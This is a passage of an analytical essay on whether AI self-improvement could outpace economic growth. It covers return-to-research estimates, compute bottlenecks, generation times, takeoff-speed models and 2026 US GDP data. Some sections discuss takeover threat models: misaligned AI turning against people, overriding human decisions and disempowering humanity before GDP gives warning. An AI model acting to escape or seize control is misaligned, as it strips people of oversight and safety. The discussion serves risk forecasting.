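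Researchers can estimate r from historical data. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, R^λ and A^β must have grown at the same rate, because otherwise the growth rate of efficiency would have changed. So r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both double every year, r is 1.

Published central estimates are mostly close to 1 or somewhat above it. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, while Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The uncertainty is large, and one of the computer vision estimates ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. All of these figures come from periods when humans did the research. Using them to predict the self-improvement loop requires assuming that AI researchers can fully replace human ones, and Eth and Davidson start from that assumption.

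### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1, AI has just taken over all AI research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. This is a fairly fast start, since by a common estimate efficiency has tripled every year in the past, which means it doubled every seven to eight months.

Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 2 this factor is about 0.71, so successive doublings take 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 months and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 4/(1 − 0.71), or about 14 months.

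| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 33 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | no finite time |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years | no finite time |

Efficiency would not actually become infinite after 14 months, or at any other time. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain that growth of this kind normally runs into frictions long before the date on which the formula reaches infinity, so it slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. They do not know at what point AI research would slow. Some parts of the software are close to their limits. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better programming can at most double its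 speed.

The time for ten doublings is therefore more informative than the time for infinitely many. Ten doublings take just seven months less at r = 1.07 than at r = 1, although only r = 1.07 counts as an explosion. Over any range that real software is likely to cover, it matters little whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1. The difference between 1 and 2 matters a great deal, because a thousandfold gain takes more than three years at r = 1 but about one year at r = 2.

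The example is also sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 2, the growth rate rises more slowly as efficiency improves, and the infinite series takes 25 months instead of 14, so two models with the same r can imply quite different amounts of warning.

### Whether chips would hold research back

In the simple loop, AI researchers need chips only to run on. In practice, they also need chips for experiments, because nobody can be sure that a new training method works without trying it. If a company multiplies its AI researchers a hundredfold without buying more chips, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

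How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If it is below 1, researchers and chips are complements, and adding more of only one helps less and less.

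*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as before. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology improves. But a constant number of human researchers could then already have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible.

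They then tried to estimate the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. The estimate was 2.58, which makes computation and researchers strong substitutes.

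In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grew, each such experiment used more computation, so its cost rose faster than wages even though computation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Both versions use data from the same companies and years, but they support opposite conclusions because they define an experiment differently.

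The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computation, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was always one third of the computation used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later cited an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research somewhat differently, but they are very far apart. The result for substitutes also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold for substitutes.

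Chips could also limit the loop because some algorithms help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, made up of a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of about 2.6 from changes that help equally at any scale. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough computation to use.

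Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible reading, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for other kinds. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out both of these problems, though even an AI that is better than any engineer has to test its designs on something.

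### More researchers or better researchers

The Jones equation treats research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace one strong one. Tadepalli objects that this is absurd for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In his own model, AI research consists of many different tasks, and progress requires all of them. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a chip produces on the tasks it can do. Improving the software raises both, but a software intelligence explosion requires each to rise fast enough.

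If efficiency rises but capability does not, the tasks that still need people limit research in the model, even when AI labour is unlimited. With the model's assumed value for how well tasks substitute for one another, automating half of the tasks allows at most about six times the research that people could do alone, and automating 90% allows at most about 370 times. This limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. If capability rises but efficiency does not, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips over all of them, so total AI labour does not increase.

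Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of its yearly growth factor (about 2.5) by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for research staff (about 2.4), which gives 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. He uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computation, and arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

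Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only capability was in 37%, only efficiency was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. He warns that the 49% is how often the condition holds across those ranges, not the probability of an explosion.

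His more reliable result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty about an explosion comes from not knowing how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. One of the four estimates he combines is the scale-independent gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, only about 9% a year. If he used only that figure, the efficiency return would be about 0.1, and the loop would fade quickly.

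The model does not include computation for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question, and it probably makes an explosion look easier than it is. Other omissions have the opposite effect. An AI with better judgment than any human about which research to pursue would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. The share of tasks done by humans also never reaches zero, so the model does not cover what happens once AI research needs no people. People who expect a fast takeoff think most of the acceleration would happen at that stage.

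Even taken at face value, a return of 1.07 leads to a thousandfold gain in a little under three years in the worked example, so it does not support a takeoff lasting weeks. A takeoff lasting months needs a much faster start, a new kind of algorithm or a considerably higher return. The upper part of Tadepalli's interval includes returns that high.

### How long each round takes

In equations like Jones's, feedback is instantaneous, so software contributes to the next improvement as soon as it improves. In practice, somebody has to design each improvement, train a model with it, test the model and put it to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and argues that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

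Suppose that a system adds the square of its current level in each six-month round. Starting from 2, it rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and exceeds three million after two years. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after three months. The version with fixed-length rounds never reaches infinity, because any period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

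Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without having a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity. An exponential grows by the same factor in each round. In the example, the factor keeps rising, from 3 to 7 to 43, so the sequence eventually overtakes any exponential, but its value on any given date is still finite. In the Jones equation with AI labour, all growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote, but Ord's analysis shows that this is a consequence of the chosen equation.

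Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds of self-improvement shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on would take two years in total, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on would not shorten quickly enough, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds do shorten quickly enough, it is enough for each one to add the same small, fixed amount of capability.

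In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how self-improvement could produce infinitely many doublings of computer speed in a finite time. If computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years. But factories cannot produce new chips, and developers cannot train new models, in an arbitrarily short time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per generation could approach zero. Rewriting the programs around a model may take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

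The worked example has the same problem. At r = 2, the tenth doubling would take only about five days. If each round of training and testing a model took at least a month, the calculation would stop being valid before the tenth doubling, unless one round could produce several doublings.

Ord describes a more plausible course, in which progress begins as an exponential set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds of improvement become shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, then levels off as the software approaches some limit. The middle part could still be extremely fast. His argument rules out literal infinities, which few people in the field expect, but a takeoff of a year or two remains possible.

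Ord also concludes that current measurements can't establish whether an explosion in the mathematical sense will occur, because that depends on how the relationship between capability and further progress continues at levels nobody has reached. If an AI company's software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the same pattern could continue forever without an asymptote. A return above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and a return below 1 is some evidence against it, but neither is conclusive unless one assumes a particular equation. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for training new models, since this would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

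### Has the acceleration started?

Tadepalli asks whether past trends would eventually lead to an explosion if they continued. Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it is now, breaking it into links and measuring each link's elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its total strength, and progress sustains its own acceleration if that product is above 1.

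They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single score. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, equivalent to r = 1. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

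Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. An effect of 15% per point would have required about a ninefold gain over the same range.

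This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself for most of that period. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because 9% is an average and the effect appears to be growing. For example, if the gain had risen steadily from 3% for the first of the 16 points to 15% for the last, the average would be 9% and the loop would have just reached the threshold. Staff reports are also a poor measure of research output, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments. The paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

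If a self-improvement loop did begin, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of the software than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose half of a model's computation goes to a process that AI can improve without limit, and half to one it can't improve at all. Eliminating the first half only doubles overall efficiency. During that doubling, measurements might show a rapidly strengthening loop, but it would stall soon afterwards unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

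### Accelerating AI without accelerating output

Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad AI capabilities separately. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, and only broad capabilities raise output. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration therefore does not depend on broad capabilities, so in this model AI software can improve faster and faster while output hardly responds.

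The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI learns best where a computer can check the answer. It is easy to test whether a new algorithm trains a model more cheaply, but much harder to test whether a business strategy was wise. The training data for many practical jobs may also not exist. They expect rapid progress in programming and mathematics and slow progress in less orderly work.

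Kokotajlo's argument depends on the assumption that the narrow skills come first. This model makes that assumption precise but does not show that it is true, because the authors separated the two kinds of skill by definition, a division they call a strong simplification. Programming belongs to both groups, so an acceleration in programming skill would probably affect the software industry even if restaurants and building sites were unaffected.

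A narrow acceleration would also not be dangerous by itself, because a system that is excellent at making training cheaper but bad at everything else has no obvious way to overpower anyone. For AI to become dangerous before growth accelerates, the skills that make it dangerous must improve along with the narrow ones. This seems fairly plausible for hacking, which relies heavily on programming and has results that are easy to check. It is less clear for persuading officials or running a long operation against human opposition, which look more like the broad skills that would also be useful in business.

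Cunningham and colleagues mention another possibility that is closer to the original scenario. A narrow system trying only to improve its test results might discover a general way of learning from very little experience, and its skills could then quickly become broad. People outside the company would have seen years of progress in software and mathematics with little effect on the economy, followed by a system that could learn almost any job. Byrnes's new algorithm could arrive this way too. The model allows for such a discovery but includes no estimate of its likelihood.

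The paper also considers feedback loops that involve revenue. More capable AI earns more, the earnings pay for chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. A single company can sustain this loop while GDP barely changes. A loop that began with software alone could therefore become stronger as revenue grew, and this would show up in the company's accounts long before it showed up in national statistics.

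### From efficiency to danger

In most of these models, what accelerates is efficiency, meaning how much work the same chips can do. Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion in the supply of labour, and that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. A thousandfold gain in efficiency could mean a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because they could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that was the better use of their time.

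The missing part is difficult to add because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, which is logarithmic, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Other measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI with an infinite METR time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability, but it might still be unable to learn a new subject quickly or have an original idea. This is another reason for caution about Tadepalli's capability return, which depends on METR's time horizon.

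None of the models includes a point of no return. Cunningham and colleagues and Ord both discuss how rapid progress would leave less time for safety research and for governments to react, but their equations do not include these concerns. To include them, a model would need a level of capability at which people begin to lose control, and an estimate of how quickly they could respond as AI approached that level. Nobody has good estimates of either. In terms of Kokotajlo's comparison, the models provide some information about how soon one capability might follow another, but none about the delay between a dangerous capability and the loss of control.

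The mathematical threshold for an explosion is therefore a poor guide to whether AI would be dangerous. A loop with a return of 2 could run out of improvements after three doublings, leaving software eight times as efficient but not dangerous. On the other hand, Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Progress that would have taken human researchers a decade would then take a year, and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

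## Why GDP might not move first, and what it shows now

The models of self-improvement describe how fast AI software might become more capable, but not how long the rest of the economy would take to respond. Before total output rises, people have to start using the software, pay for it, build the machines it runs on and let it do work that used to need a person. Kokotajlo's comparison treats all of this as one delay. A long delay alone doesn't show that AI could become dangerous before GDP accelerates, because some obstacles to growth would also hinder an AI trying to take power. His argument therefore depends on the obstacles that would slow growth without hindering such an AI.

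### Obstacles between capability and output

Economists have measured slow adoption better than the other obstacles. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's economics team, estimates that AI could do about 14% of the work people did in the US in mid-2026. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time. The paper therefore assumes that people use AI for 10% of the work it could do, which is about 1.4% of all work. If firms caught up overnight, use would rise tenfold without any change in the technology. An AI could become dangerous before firms adopt it widely, since it could be running in a single company's data centre.

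Regulation also slows growth more than it slows danger. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will keep AI from changing fields like housing and medicine unless the technology is politically revolutionary. If so, very strong AI tools could exist for years without making most people richer. But building codes and drug trials do not restrain a company that uses AI to improve its own software, or stop an agent from breaking into computer networks.

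High early prices can hide a technology completely. In a model that Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, present, firms can spend their capital on equipment for human workers or on robots that replace the workers. Robots are worth building only once

K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

Here K/L is capital per worker, θ is how much labour a unit of capital provides as a robot, and α measures how important equipment is in production. Below the threshold, firms build no robots even though they know how, and output is the same as if nobody had invented them. Above it, robots replace workers and growth accelerates. A tenfold improvement in robots lowers the threshold tenfold, but affects output only if the economy then crosses it. As Kokotajlo pointed out, even if a system is too expensive for general use, someone may still pay for one for a political or military purpose.

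The need for physical investment would hold back economic growth and a dangerous AI more evenly. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988 to capital deepening, or more equipment per worker. Growth of 30% a year would need robots, factories and power stations on a scale that takes years to build. An AI that had defeated its opponents would also need people or robots to keep the electricity on and make new chips. If it could persuade or force people to do this, it could act before the robots existed. Otherwise it would have a reason to wait for the robots, and building them would show up in GDP.

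Some of what AI does never enters GDP. If a person writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured output may fall even though the person still has a will. Korinek and colleagues leave household uses of AI out of their model because those uses are largely outside GDP. Companies' own AI development is also hard to see in the accounts. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training large models and refining data as a running expense rather than an investment.

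### The tasks that remain

Even if everyone used AI as much as they could, the gain in output would depend heavily on the work AI could not do. IESE, a business school, cites the economist William Baumol's insight that growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. As a task becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so improving it further matters less. Korinek and colleagues build this into their model by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which makes the tasks complements.

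A calculation with their formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 30% of all costs and does them at a hundredth of the price, while the people it displaces move to the other 70%. The cost of a unit of output falls to

(0.7 + 0.3 × √0.01)² ≈ 0.53

of its old level, so output rises by 88%. Now suppose AI becomes another hundred times cheaper at the same tasks. The cost falls to 0.49, and output rises by only another 8%. By then the automated tasks account for less than half of one percent of spending.

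The calculation ignores the extra equipment that a richer economy would build. Even so, the first gain would be impossible to overlook, because spread over ten years it means growth of about 6.5% a year from AI alone. The second gain could go unnoticed. For example, AI that already did most programming could become vastly better at it with little further effect on GDP, although the improvement might matter a great deal for hacking or AI research.

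Faster research has a similarly small effect at first. Epoch AI estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of US labour productivity growth, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI tripled the pace of all research and everything else stayed the same, growth would rise by about 0.8 points. In theoretical work, Trammell and Korinek find that growth rises dramatically if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, because the supply of workers no longer limits output. They find that automating research alone may not have this effect. They think growth will probably become very rapid eventually, even if present economic data give no sign of it.

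### A small sector that doubles every year

A fast-growing sector also has little effect on total output while it is small. In this invented example, AI-driven activity starts at 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%.

| Year | AI activity (1 at the start) | AI share of output at year's end | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
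| 3 | 8 | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 21.8% | 15.2% |

AI activity grows sixteenfold before total growth passes 10%. Total growth each year is 3% plus 0.97 times AI's share at the start of the year, so it reaches 10% only once that share reaches about 7%. At a share of 0.1%, total growth would be 3.1%, which would be indistinguishable from an ordinary year.

This example has no sudden jump, and the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Output slightly more than doubles between the end of the third year and the end of the seventh, and it never doubles within one year. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano put the boundary between slow and fast takeoff at AI output roughly tripling each year, if AI simply replaces people. Below that rate, the economy has time to double over four years before it doubles in one. A government that tracked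 AI companies' sales would see the trend from the first year, while one that waited for 10% growth would act in the fifth.

Kokotajlo's two mixed cases depend on different obstacles. The first, a slow takeoff in which growth leaps abruptly from 3% to 300%, needs a very long adoption lag. The table suggests that growth can stay near 3% only while AI activity is below about 1% of output. One percent of world output is more than a trillion dollars a year, so the large profits in his story are possible. But if a sector of that size kept doubling, it would show up in total growth within two or three years, and the point of no return would have to come before then.

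The second case, a fast takeoff with gradual growth, requires only that the AI be expensive and kept somewhat secret. If the government's human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, it is worth using for military planning or AI research but little else. Growth picks up gradually as the price falls, after the important events are over. The economic lag can be shorter than in the first case, because it has to last only as long as the fast takeoff, but this case also requires a sudden gain in capability, which the first does not.

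### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model that combined many of these elements. It is compute-centric because it treats AI capability as a smooth function of "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the model, as AI becomes more capable, companies spend more on it and AI does more of the research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster.

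Davidson measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, to when it could do all of it. His best guess was that reaching 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as reaching 20%. He expected AI research to be easier to automate than the economy in general, so by the 20% point AI would already be doing more than 20% of AI research. He thought 40% was possible, which would make research about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

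He put the chance of a takeoff in under three months at about 10%, under a year at 25%, under three years at 50% and under ten years at 80%, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive work arrives by 2100. When he instead measured from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research to the point where it could do all of it, the chances were 10% for under a year, 30% for under three years and 70% for under ten. The second set describes a slower takeoff because it starts counting earlier, while people still do most of the research. Even the shortest of these takeoffs could happen through rapid, continuous improvement without a sudden jump in capability.

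Davidson distinguished this from the takeoff in AI's economic impact. If developers aligned AI, he expected its deployment to grow from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks in about ten years, while the capability to do those tasks would take about three. If they failed, he expected the impact to arrive faster than the capability had, because AI systems could at some point all turn against people and override the human decisions that had limited them. The second case is close to the scenario examined here, although it begins from continuous progress.

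Davidson also thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy outside AI research, though he called this number especially unreliable. He did not go higher mainly because $3 trillion corresponds to only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to need the ability to do at least 60% before it could disempower humanity. But $3 trillion was about 3% of world output at the time, and if AI added that much over three years, growth would rise by only one point a year. AI could therefore add considerably more than $3 trillion before the point of no return without pushing growth to the 9% that Kokotajlo regarded as noticeable. So on Davidson's assumptions, the chance of danger before noticeable growth should be higher than 15%.

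Later models cover the economic half in more detail. *GATE* (2025) follows the path from investment in computation, through automation, to output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a result that surprised the model's developers. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, though exceeding 30% growth requires automating 50 to 70%. Kokotajlo had used 30% of tasks to illustrate when growth might accelerate, and this result makes his guess look reasonable. It also places the acceleration long before AI can do everything, which leaves less time for AI to become dangerous first.

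By contrast, models of a software intelligence explosion, which focus on AI research itself, drop Davidson's assumption that chips keep accumulating. In these models, the fastest part of the takeoff therefore needs less of the investment that normally shows up in GDP.

### Growth of 4 or 5% after a capability explosion

Some economists now accept most of AI companies' predictions about capability but reject their predictions about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider annual growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

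They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be before thinking about growth rates. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot but requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on intuition but hardly an argument, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from an economy in which machines could not do most kinds of thinking.

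Moll and Imas grant that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion. Their case is that it does so only if five things all hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI makes cheap, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce materials and other goods that still need people.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
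- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

The fourth condition matters here because one of their reasons for expecting lower growth is that AI may do serious damage. Frequent and destructive cyberattacks by AI would lower GDP, and anyone using growth as a warning sign would take the lower figure as evidence that AI was less of a concern.

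Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says that he and Andrew Ho win unless US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Those odds are fair if the chance of explosive growth is 20%, although money would be worth less to MacAskill's side if they won, because the world would suddenly be so much richer. The bet covers only growth, so the sceptics would technically still be on course to win if AI caused a catastrophe in 2031 while growth was still 4%.

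Korinek and colleagues work out how different combinations of AI capability and adoption would affect the US economy in 2030, but they do not make a forecast.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
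| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The scenarios also differ in how much AI helps with each task. It raises productivity by about 35% in the modest scenario and more than doubles it in the extreme one. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with AI doing about 30% of all work, which is close to Epoch AI's result. Even in the substantial scenario, growth would be faster than the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7% in 1999.

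In all three scenarios, capability and adoption rise together. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, says that the extreme scenario would probably require both recursively self-improving AI and quick adoption. None of the scenarios combines self-improving AI with slow adoption, the combination that matters most for a dangerous takeoff. As a rough estimate from the table, if AI could do 50% of all work by 2030 but people used it for only 10% of what it could do, it would be doing 5% of all work. That share is slightly higher than in the modest scenario and a sixth of that in the extreme one. The larger gain on each task would push output somewhat above the modest scenario's figure, but growth would probably look unremarkable.

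In the model's extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks such as laboratory work. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound. Their model omits some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other, so it cannot reproduce the explosive acceleration in another 2026 model that Korinek wrote with Davidson and two others. More than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technology, while other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

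If Moll and Imas are right, AI can become enormously capable while growth stays at 4 or 5%, so GDP would give little warning of anything AI might do. They do not conclude that AI is likely to take over, and their reasons for expecting slow growth do not support that idea, but those reasons also mean that slow growth should not reassure anyone about the risk. A reader who finds them convincing should worry less about sudden unemployment and rely less on GDP as a warning sign.

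### The case for rapid spread

Christiano and others on his side of the dispute expect AI products to have short development cycles and spread much faster than earlier technologies did. A company that improves a model can put it on the same servers, behind the same interface, and its customers can use it that day without having to rebuild a factory first. Christiano wrote that it was "extremely easy to imagine" AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before it became superintelligent, and that one could list enough applications to reach that total.

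He also thinks that people and AI produce more together than separately. An AI that can work reliably for an hour but not for a month is of limited use alone, but a person who plans the month can give it hundreds of one-hour jobs. This raises output early, while AI is still incomplete. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Once AI is strong, its need for human help limits what it adds, which is Baumol's point about the remaining tasks. Both effects smooth the path of output, which counts against a jump in growth from 3% to 300%.

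Yet in the same reply, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own output definition, from 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay to between 40 and 50%. Most of that probability was on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky's side had in mind. One of his reasons was that AI systems might mostly work on AI research even though very few people do. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress could accelerate once AI was doing the work of millions of people instead of billions. A few million workers are about a thousandth of the world's workforce, far too few to raise world output noticeably.

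So Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, accepts a version of the claim that narrow capabilities could accelerate first, but he disputes that commercial use would be negligible by then. The present evidence on adoption is mixed. Programmers took up AI very quickly, and Korinek and colleagues assume slower adoption in all their scenarios than the recent spread of language models would suggest. But they also estimate that people use AI for only a tenth of the work it could do. Rapid adoption in software and slow adoption elsewhere would fit Kokotajlo's argument better than Christiano's, because software is the industry most closely connected to AI research.

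### US output in 2026

The US is the natural place to look for an early acceleration in GDP growth, because most of the leading AI companies are there. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should accelerate in a few countries first.

US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released by the statistics agency BEA on 25 November. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output actually rose by 1.1% in the third quarter. First-quarter growth was 2.1%, which brings the average for the three quarters to about 2.9%, slightly below the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in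 Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Forecasters do not expect the third quarter's pace to last, and Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) reports estimates of 2.9% for the fourth.

AI investment played a large part in third-quarter growth. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes much of the upward revision, from a first estimate of 3.4%, to AI infrastructure construction, software investment and consumer spending. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (Niu, 2026), from the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, reports that business investment in equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8%, its third straight quarter of double-digit growth, and that investment in software, research and similar products grew at 13.6%.

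Much of the equipment came from abroad, however. GDP counts what a country produces, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. If a company buys $100 million of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and US GDP does not change. Niu puts the drag from trade in the third quarter at 3.2 percentage points, about 2.6 from imports. Niu connects this drag with the AI industry's dependence on Asian chips and servers, though not all of those imports were for AI. Private demand inside the US grew at 5.8%. Output grew considerably more slowly, partly because foreign factories met some of that demand.

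Imported servers add nothing to US GDP because imports are subtracted, but they do count in gross world product, as production in Taiwan or South Korea. The drawback of Kokotajlo's preference for the most advanced country is that US figures miss a good part of the effort to build AI, though they may show its use earlier than world figures do.

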